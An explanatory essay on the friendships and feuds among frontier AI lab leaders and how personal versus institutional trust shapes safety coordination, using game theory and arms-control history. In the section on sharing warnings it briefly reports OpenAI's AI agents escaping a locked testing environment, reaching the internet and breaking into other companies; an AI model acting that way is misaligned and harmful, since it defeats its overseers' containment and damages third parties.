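# Personal relationships among AI company leaders and their effect on safety coordination

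## The leaders, and what coordination would ask of them

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. These five compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Their leaders have dealt with one another for years, some as colleagues and some as opponents in court. Several now say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

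Safety coordination means rival labs acting jointly to reduce the risk from AI. They might warn each other of dangers, test each other's models, adopt common standards or limit how fast they develop AI. Observers disagree about how far the leaders' friendships and feuds affect coordination. Some think rivals can agree only as far as their leaders trust one another. Others think money and competition determine whether labs coordinate, whoever is in charge, and some worry more about rivals who get on too well. To judge between these views, it helps to know who the leaders are, what each can promise on a company's behalf, and what the company would give up by keeping that promise.

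### Who runs the labs, and who can commit them

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, but Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, now runs much of the company. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). By late August he was in charge of daily operations, according to Parekh's newsletter item *AI* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. An informal promise from Altman to a rival would need Brockman's cooperation to have much effect.

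Neither of them formally has final authority. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. OpenAI agreed to these and other terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in exchange for the state's consent to its restructuring. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors deciding a safety question must consider only the company's mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, which gives them a legal defense if they choose an expensive slowdown.

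The two boards overlap heavily, though. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, including Altman. At the restructuring, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to that committee, but he has only an observer's seat at the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". If that is right, Altman can in practice commit OpenAI for as long as the directors go along. The safety committee could then hold the company to a promise about releases. A promise about the speed of research would be harder for the committee to enforce, because a lab can keep improving a model that it has not released.

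At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. The company went public in late 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two bodies share control of the company, according to its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

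Dario Amodei is therefore one of seven founders who vote as a block. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's, and that the block ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

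In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*).

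*谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, covers a November interview in which Kavukcuoglu said he still worked very closely with Hassabis but conceded that Hassabis's attention had moved away from frontier language models. Kavukcuoglu also called staying at the frontier the company's top priority. Hassabis remains the Google figure whom other lab leaders know best, and he can still argue for restraint inside the company. But Pichai is the one who could order it, subject to Alphabet's board and to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have long held a majority of the votes.

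Elon Musk is the least constrained of the leaders. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, whose AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* that SpaceX had recently merged with xAI when it raised the money from public investors in June. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers that he will be able to control every matter that needs shareholder approval, including the election of the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, has long held comparable power there, also through shares with extra votes. Either man could commit his company almost alone, then withdraw the commitment the next day with nobody inside the company in a position to object. A rival dealing with Musk or Zuckerberg therefore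 depends on the person more than a rival dealing with OpenAI does.

### Four kinds of coordination

The trust an arrangement needs depends mainly on how much a lab loses if its partner cheats and how long the cheating can stay hidden. On that basis, sharing warnings needs the least trust, followed by cross-testing models, then common standards, then pacing development. This order is a judgement about typical cases, and it has exceptions.

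**Sharing warnings.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A competitor that hears early about such an incident can check its own systems for the same fault. The sender loses little if the competitor never returns the favour. But the sender needs some confidence that the recipient will keep the details from journalists and salespeople, and the recipient needs to believe that the warning is real and not a ploy to slow it down. A warning that reveals how to make models more capable could hurt the sender more than signing up to a modest standard would.

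In **cross-testing**, each lab runs its own safety tests on the other's models. The tester learns where a competitor's product is weak, may pick up hints of how it was built, and could publish an unflattering account. The owner limits the possible damage by choosing which model to share and can cut off access at any time. Labs can reduce the risk further by exchanging only released models, but this makes the tests less useful because the most capable models are often unreleased.

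**Common standards.** These are shared rules on what a lab must test, and what protections it must have, before it releases a model. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each published a proposal within about five weeks in 2026, while Hassabis still ran DeepMind, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* set them side by side. All three want outside testing of frontier models. They differ over the referee:

- Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release from its first day.
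- Hassabis wants a body that the industry pays for and the government supervises, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of market access.
- Altman wants an international forum under American leadership, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

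These proposals require quite different amounts of trust between rivals. In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, each lab relies on the others to submit their models in good faith, and a lab that quietly tests less can release each model sooner. Under Amodei's plan, a lab mostly has to trust an agency instead of its rivals. Drafting the rules also raises suspicion, because a standard can favor the company that wrote it. Critics already fear that any of these schemes would entrench the largest labs, which have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification.

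**Pacing** means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. It requires a company to hold back on the thing it competes on. Months of lost progress are hard to recover, and a rival's secret training run may not be discovered until the finished model appears. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios, the signatories accept that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

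Anthropic appears to make much the same distinction. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access) whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It can tolerate letting assessors in even if nobody follows, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it slowed down alone.

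### What trust means here

Personal trust is one leader's belief that another particular leader will keep an agreement even when breaking it would be advantageous. Expecting a competitor to act in its own interest requires no such trust. Institutional trust is confidence that rules, inspection and penalties will make others comply, whoever leads them. A leader who expects Musk to honour a limit because he gave his word has personal trust in him. Expecting him to honour the limit because inspectors would catch SpaceX breaking it is institutional trust, and depends little on the leader's opinion of Musk.

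Liking a rival is different from trusting one, since people can enjoy the company of someone they expect to trick them and readily take the word of someone they dislike. Musk, a longtime rival of Hassabis, publicly praised Hassabis's regulatory proposal, and he could do so without liking Hassabis or trusting Google to comply.

Familiarity is also different from trust, though people often treat it as a proxy. Knowing someone well gives you evidence of how they behave under pressure, which may be a reason to distrust them. Several of these leaders worked together before they fell out, so some of the deepest distrust in the industry is between people who know each other well.

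Personal trust is also short-lived, because leaders change. A rival who was sure in July 2026 that Hassabis would keep a promise to pace development had to judge Kavukcuoglu and Pichai a few weeks later. Trust in an institution can outlast a change of leaders, as long as the institution survives it.

### When trust is enough, and when it isn't

A small example shows what trust can do. Two labs each choose whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is overall for the lab making the choice, including its profit, safety and standing. I made up the numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

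| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both labs prefer pacing together (4 each) to racing together (2 each), and pacing alone is the worst result. The open question is what a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back (the bottom-left cell).

Suppose first that it gains 3. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. A lab that paces then gains 4*p* on average, and a lab that races gains 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least two-thirds. If the lab thinks *p* is 50%, it expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would much prefer that both pace. If it thinks *p* is 80%, it expects 3.2 from pacing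 and 2.8 from racing, so it paces. Its choice depends on what it believes about its rival, even when the technology and the market stay the same.

Personal trust could change a leader's decision if, for example, a private conversation raises their estimate that a rival will pace from 50% to 80%. But the rival's leader must also be more than two-thirds confident, and coordination gets harder with more companies. Each of the five companies has four rivals. If a single racer is enough to spoil pacing for the rest, a lab needs a two-thirds chance that all four rivals pace. That takes about 90% confidence in each of them if their choices are independent. One rival at 50% keeps the combined chance below two-thirds, however reliable the other three are.

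Now suppose that racing against a pacer yields 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both paced. Racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing at every possible value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word, so if the game is played once, no amount of trust makes pacing the better choice.

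Trust changes what a lab expects the other to do, but not the payoffs. How much trust a lab needs before it will cooperate depends on how much cheating pays. It must be two-thirds sure that the other lab will cooperate when cheating pays 3, 80% sure when it pays 3.5, and certain when it pays 4. Above 4, no amount of trust is enough. Changing the payoffs takes something else, such as a penalty worth 2 on any lab caught racing, which would cut the payoff from cheating from 5 to 3. Liking can affect payoffs a little, which is another reason to distinguish it from trust. A leader who would hate to betray a friend gains less from cheating, and one who loathes a rival may gain more.

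Much of the disagreement about whether these leaders' relationships matter is about whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still want to race if it knew that the others had stopped, whereas in a stag hunt it would prefer to stop too. Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab slowing alone risks defeat, but that risk is present in both games, since a lab that slows alone scores 0 in each.

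A lead in AI may compound, because labs increasingly use their models to build better ones. Mowshowitz thinks this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Kavukcuoglu credits the same process for DeepMind's recent gains. Compounding also weakens the usual reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is that the other players can punish cheating in the next round. Labs compete again with every new model, but the threat of punishment means little to a company that expects one round to put it permanently ahead.

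But winning is worth less if the winner cannot control what it has built. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke out in July, so it could tolerate at least a brief pause that its competitors did not match. Altman has since told reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest". That sounds like someone in an assurance game, but it is weak evidence, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same. In both games, a lab benefits from persuading the others to slow down, and it benefits most if it intends to keep racing.

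## How the main friendships and feuds formed

Three of the five American frontier labs began because someone distrusted the people running an earlier one. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 to keep Google from controlling AI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. These leaders often guess whether a rival would keep a promise based on something the rival did years ago, which the two usually remember differently.

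### Musk, Page and Hassabis

Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page were close friends for years, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes an argument between them at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk worried that machines might replace humans. Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favoring his own species. The New York Times reported a very similar argument at a party in 2015, so they may have argued about this more than once.

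Page has said little in public about the quarrel. The fullest account of his side comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard one of these arguments and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is a natural and desirable development and that too much fear of AI could delay its benefits. If his account is right, the two men disagreed about what a good future looks like, which is harder to compromise on than how many safety tests to run.

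Hassabis became involved because Musk and Page both wanted his company, DeepMind. Musk had met him in 2012 and invested early in the company. According to Isaacson, when Musk learned in late 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to assemble a rival bid and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway in January 2014 because he wanted its computing power for his research, and he got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the technology. Musk hosted a meeting of that board at SpaceX in 2015 and, in Isaacson's account, concluded that it was a sham.

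Musk objected to who would control DeepMind. If his own bid had succeeded, the company would still have been under a single billionaire's control.

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk in an email that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit.

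*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the reporting of Kevin Roose, a journalist who has written *The AGI Chronicles*, a book on the lab leaders. In that account, Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed modern AI, and the public to see the results only once the big problems were solved. A second well-funded lab made that plan much less workable. Musk and Altman thought they were breaking up a dangerous monopoly, but people at DeepMind could easily have thought they were starting a race.

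### Musk and Altman

By 2017 OpenAI needed more money than its donors were giving, and its founders discussed converting it into a for-profit company. Musk demanded majority control, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that this risked an "AGI dictatorship", which was much the same argument Musk had made against Page. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.)

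Musk also suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla in emails that OpenAI later published. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* recounts that he left in early 2018 after failing to win over the other leaders.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that he had given $38 million to start a charity and that OpenAI then blindsided him by creating a for-profit arm that enriched Altman and Brockman (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). Altman and the other founders answered that Musk had known about the plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

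The three-week trial opened in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal.

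Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) points out that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They never decided Musk's actual claims, which were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The jury's finding does count against any suggestion that Musk learned of the change only shortly before he sued, but it doesn't establish whether Altman kept faith with him in 2017.

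The trial may also have made the leaders more guarded with one another. Jurors heard extracts from Brockman's personal journal, so anyone at these companies who writes frankly about a rival now has reason to expect that opposing lawyers will read it.

### Altman, Brockman and the Amodeis

Two long investigations cover Anthropic's split from OpenAI. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote one for The Wall Street Journal, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, and To Vima republished it in 2026. Roose wrote the other for The Atlantic in September 2026, having interviewed more than 150 people for his book. Two Chinese articles, 龙玥's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), summarise it at length.

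The people involved started out as friends. Brockman knew Daniela Amodei from the payments company Stripe, and in 2016 he began spending time at the San Francisco house she shared with her brother Dario and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy interested in AI risk. Brockman once argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell the whole country what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that this was wise, and Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this as the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hagey and Jin. The disagreement evidently wasn't much of an obstacle at the time, since Amodei joined OpenAI within months, and he and Brockman stayed up late together training AI agents to play video games.

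Relations soured in 2017. Musk, who was paying most of the bills, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought was needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab could coordinate AI companies and eventually help create an international regime for advanced AI. It gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilize the world order. Amodei regarded this as close to treason and considered quitting.

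Roose, drawing on five sources, attributes what insiders called the "Countries Plan" to both Brockman and Sutskever. According to 龙玥's summary, they reasoned that governments would eventually seize a technology so important to national security, so OpenAI might as well auction the rights first and fund itself with the proceeds. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, has described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma among nations, in which each would feel it was dangerous not to pay. In a December 2017 email, Amodei objected that the plan would intensify an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

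OpenAI disputes the central claim. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project, but never selling AGI to any country. 量子位 describes countries competing to pay for priority in using a future AGI, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan about access. Both descriptions could fit the same meetings, since a plan for several governments to fund a lab in return for access might look like international cooperation to its designer and a sale to its critic. The accounts also differ on how the plan ended. Roose writes that it was shelved when Microsoft's money arrived, whereas Farrow and Marantz reported that the leadership dropped it after several employees talked of quitting.

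Amodei came to distrust Altman himself a little later, largely because of promises Altman had made. When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei felt this conflicted with the promise to him. The two promises did not necessarily conflict, because having the power to remove a chief executive is not the same as running the company. But according to VandeHei's summary of Roose, many former colleagues similarly complain that Altman tells different people different things.

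Amodei began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. One concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI was testing with selected customers in 2020. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers had approval, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned, and suspected that managers were bypassing the review process for commercial reasons. The lists could also have differed because more customers were added as the test expanded. Clark, alarmed by the rapper Kanye West's recent behavior, had to stop Altman from offering him the model.

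In the worst confrontation, some months earlier, Altman summoned the Amodeis and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela Amodei fetched her, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. Hagey and Jin do not name their source for this story. If the account is accurate, Altman contradicted himself within minutes. His accusation could still have been true, since an executive confronted in front of the Amodeis might well deny having passed it on.

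The Amodeis' colleagues had grievances too. One recalled that Dario Amodei often declared his preferred option the morally right one, which made anyone who disagreed appear not to care about safety. His allies met privately and had their own Slack channels and jargon, and managers began to suspect them of using safety to gain control of decisions, according to 量子位. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. She rebutted it point by point. The siblings had earlier kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT models, and Dario Amodei told a staff meeting that its leading researcher, Alec Radford, did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified at being used in someone else's dispute.

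Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He also wanted the safety team to have the power to stop product launches. 龙玥 reports that Amodei expected a refusal but hoped the demand would force Altman to compromise. Altman did not meet the terms, and the two sides negotiated an exit they called "the divorce". The departing group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, then had to stop for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

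Amodei and six others announced their departure on an all-staff video call that December. Clark, one of the six, typed that he loved everyone. OpenAI then removed the group from the call, cut off their email and locked their laptops.

The divorce is one of the few cases in which these people made a detailed agreement with each other, and they did it when relations were extremely bad. They had lawyers, deadlines and specific things that each side wanted, so they didn't have to trust each other's character. But they were agreeing to separate, which is easier than agreeing to hold back together.

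### The promise to stop competing

Before the split, Amodei helped write an unusual promise into OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI said it feared a race to AGI that left no time for adequate safety precautions, so it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

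This is a more drastic form of safety coordination than pacing, since the lab that is behind stops competing altogether. The leading lab also does not have to slow down in the hope that others will follow. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough to AGI. A chief executive who thought badly of the rival's leader could always sincerely conclude that the conditions were unmet. The promise therefore needed a good deal of personal trust to work, even though it was in writing.

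The argument over Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion was about whether OpenAI could still honor the promise in its charter. Preserving that promise was Amodei's top safety demand in the negotiations, according to Tech Brew. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the New Yorker's account, which draws on Amodei's notes. In that account, Altman agreed to the demand, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

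Roose's account differs slightly. In 龙玥's summary, Amodei wanted the contract to state that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition of OpenAI, and Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied about it. In the other account, Altman instead denies what is in the contract. Both accounts come largely from Amodei, and in both, Microsoft could block a merger.

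How much the veto over mergers mattered depends on what "assisting" the leading project means. OpenAI would most likely have done so by merging with it. But OpenAI could also have stopped training its own models or lent the other lab its researchers, and the veto would not obviously have prevented either. Amodei's figure of 80% is best read as an expression of his anger.

OpenAI continued to cite the promise, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that after removing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's directors even approached Amodei about merging the two companies and becoming chief executive, but the idea did not get far.

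OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes more emphasis on economic benefits than in the 2018 charter. By 2026, the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance was a company run by Amodei. It is hard to imagine either Altman or Amodei handing over to the other, but investors who had put tens of billions of dollars into either company would have objected whatever the two men thought of each other.

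### Davos and New Delhi

Amodei gets on far better with Hassabis. Amodei worked at Google before he joined OpenAI. In 2019, when he was already pessimistic about OpenAI's direction, he considered moving to DeepMind, but his colleague Jared Kaplan suggested starting a company instead.

In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said he would welcome a somewhat slower pace, so that society had time to adapt. Amodei was sympathetic but thought competition with China made slowing down impossible. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

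That is about as direct a statement of personal trust as any of these leaders has made. But it risked little, because it was made in public, sitting next to the man concerned, and depended on a condition that neither could fulfil. It left out Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, any of whom could have carried on racing. Seven months later, Hassabis no longer ran DeepMind. It has also been easier for Amodei and Hassabis to stay friendly than it ever was for Amodei and Altman. Hassabis has never been Amodei's boss or had to share credit with him, and Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic does well.

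A month after Davos, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi closed an AI summit in New Delhi by having the technology leaders on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, awkwardly touched elbows instead. The picture spread around the world as proof of a feud, but statements from both companies are better evidence. Amodei has called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages, according to Roose. Hagey and Jin found that he compared Musk's lawsuit against Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. After OpenAI took on classified work during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious". People at OpenAI describe the Amodeis as power-hungry hypocrites who present their ambition as virtue.

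Even so, 量子位 notes that the two companies cooperate on AI safety, though almost nobody expects their leaders to reconcile. The leaders' contempt for each other has evidently not prevented the less demanding kinds of coordination.

### Principle and status

It would be useful to know how much these feuds are about AI and how much they are about rank and credit, because the remedies differ. Two leaders who disagree about when a model is safe to release might accept an outside test, but a test wouldn't help if they resent each other getting credit.

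Some of the disputes are clearly matters of principle. Page and Musk disagreed about whether it matters if machines replace us. Amodei opposed the Countries Plan and was ready to leave over it, even though it might have paid for his own research. OpenAI's side also has principles, which its critics tend to forget. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story rested on fear and the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She was writing a sales memo, but Brockman had made a similar case in the group house ten years earlier, when there was no rival to sell against.

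Other disputes were just as clearly about status. In 2018 Amodei was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. When Amodei became vice president of research in 2019, Altman promised the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and reported that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The competition for status has continued between their companies. OpenAI and Anthropic raced to go public first in 2026, partly to establish their own chief executive as "the leading voice of AI", as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported.

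The demands for control are hard to interpret. Musk wanted a majority of OpenAI, and Amodei wanted a veto over its launches and direct access to its board. Such demands would be expected from someone who believed that AI could be catastrophic and that his colleagues were careless, but also from someone who wanted power and had found a respectable reason to seek it. OpenAI's managers suspected Amodei of wanting power, and he suspected them of dropping safety whenever it cost money. The same events were consistent with both suspicions.

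Amodei's departure doesn't settle the question either. He says he left because OpenAI's models were advancing faster than its safety work (Tech Brew, 2026). This is plausible because he gave up a senior job to start what he planned as a research lab of about 50 people, which was not an obvious route to fame in 2021. But his refusal to work with Brockman suggests a personal motive, and running his own company ended any argument over who got the credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* treats Hagey's reporting as good evidence for both the safety explanation and the personal one, which seems right.

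The sources are also lopsided. Amodei compiled more than 200 pages of notes as events happened, whereas Altman has mostly offered denials or said he does not remember. Notes made at the time are generally better evidence than memories several years old, but Amodei chose what to write down, and he was already looking for examples of being misled.

By now the two motives may have merged. Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged America to build the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. VandeHei writes that Amodei thinks he must get to powerful AI before "the reckless" do, and that it is unclear whether this means China or Altman. If it includes Altman, Amodei's low opinion of his former boss is one of his reasons for building AI quickly, and even he probably could not say how much of that reason is about safety.

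## The view that relationships decide what rivals can agree

If Amodei builds AI faster partly because he distrusts Altman, then better relations between them might let both companies slow down. Some observers go further and think that trust between leaders limits what rivals can agree. In their view, leaders who trust each other can take risks for a deal that other leaders would have to refuse. Nobody has tested this idea properly on AI companies. The best-developed version concerns heads of state and comes from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations at the University of Birmingham. His book *Trusting Enemies* (2018) examines how the leaders of hostile countries come to trust each other.

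### How enemies come to trust each other

A leader who wants peace has to persuade an enemy who expects the worst. The standard advice is to send a costly signal, meaning a gesture that somebody with bad intentions would not make. Wheeler thinks this overlooks how suspicious people reason. The receiver decides whether a gesture looks costly, and someone convinced that a rival is dishonest can find a selfish motive for almost any sacrifice. He argues that the relationship has to change before the receiver will believe the signals. He restated the argument in reply to two reviewers of his book in *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), by Jervis, Stein and colleagues.

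The process starts when a leader considers that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own side may have caused some of that fear. Wheeler calls this "security dilemma sensibility". In a security dilemma, each side arms to protect itself, which frightens the other into arming too. An Anthropic executive with this sensibility would ask whether OpenAI's leaders are rushing releases because they fear Anthropic.

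The leader then has to check the hunch in person, often over several meetings. Wheeler thinks people reveal things about their character face to face that they could easily hide in a letter, although scholars disagree about how well leaders read each other. If both leaders like what they see, they may form a bond in which each comes to see the other as a human being and to count the other's security among their own interests.

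Finally, suspicion stops. A leader with ordinary, calculating trust weighs the chance of betrayal and judges it low enough. In her review *Trusting Enemies*, van de Wetering (2018) explains that leaders with a full bond no longer make this calculation, even though betrayal remains possible. Many good relationships never get this far. George H. W. Bush came away from his 1989 summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev thinking well of him, but within months he worried whether Gorbachev would keep his word not to use violence in the Baltic republics.

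Wheeler claims that trust does more than raise a leader's estimate that a rival will cooperate. If each leader starts to care what happens to the other, the payoffs change too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab got 4 if both labs paced and 5 if it raced while its rival paced, in which case the rival got 0. Suppose its leader now values each point the rival gets at a quarter of a point. Pacing together is then worth 4 + 1 = 5, the same as racing while the rival paces. If the leader cares any more than that, pacing becomes the better reply to a rival who paces, while racing is still the better reply to one who races. Trust cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, but a fairly modest amount of concern for a rival could turn it into an assurance game like this one, which trust can solve.

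This is the best theoretical argument for the importance of relationships, but it fits presidents better than chief executives. A president can reasonably decide that the country is safer when its enemy feels safe, but a chief executive would struggle to persuade shareholders that a competitor's gains are worth a quarter of their own. To apply to companies, the argument would have to be that a frightened competitor takes risks that endanger everyone, including the shareholders.

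### From Geneva to the missile treaty

Wheeler's strongest example is the relationship between Gorbachev and US President Ronald Reagan. It produced the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) follows the two men from their first meeting to the signing.

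Reagan and Gorbachev began with very little trust. The Soviet Union had walked out of arms talks after NATO deployed new American missiles in Western Europe, and returned only in March 1985. Reagan privately described Gorbachev as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". But some of Gorbachev's advisers thought the two countries were caught in a spiral of mutual fear, and he accepted that Soviet forces gave the West real reason to be afraid.

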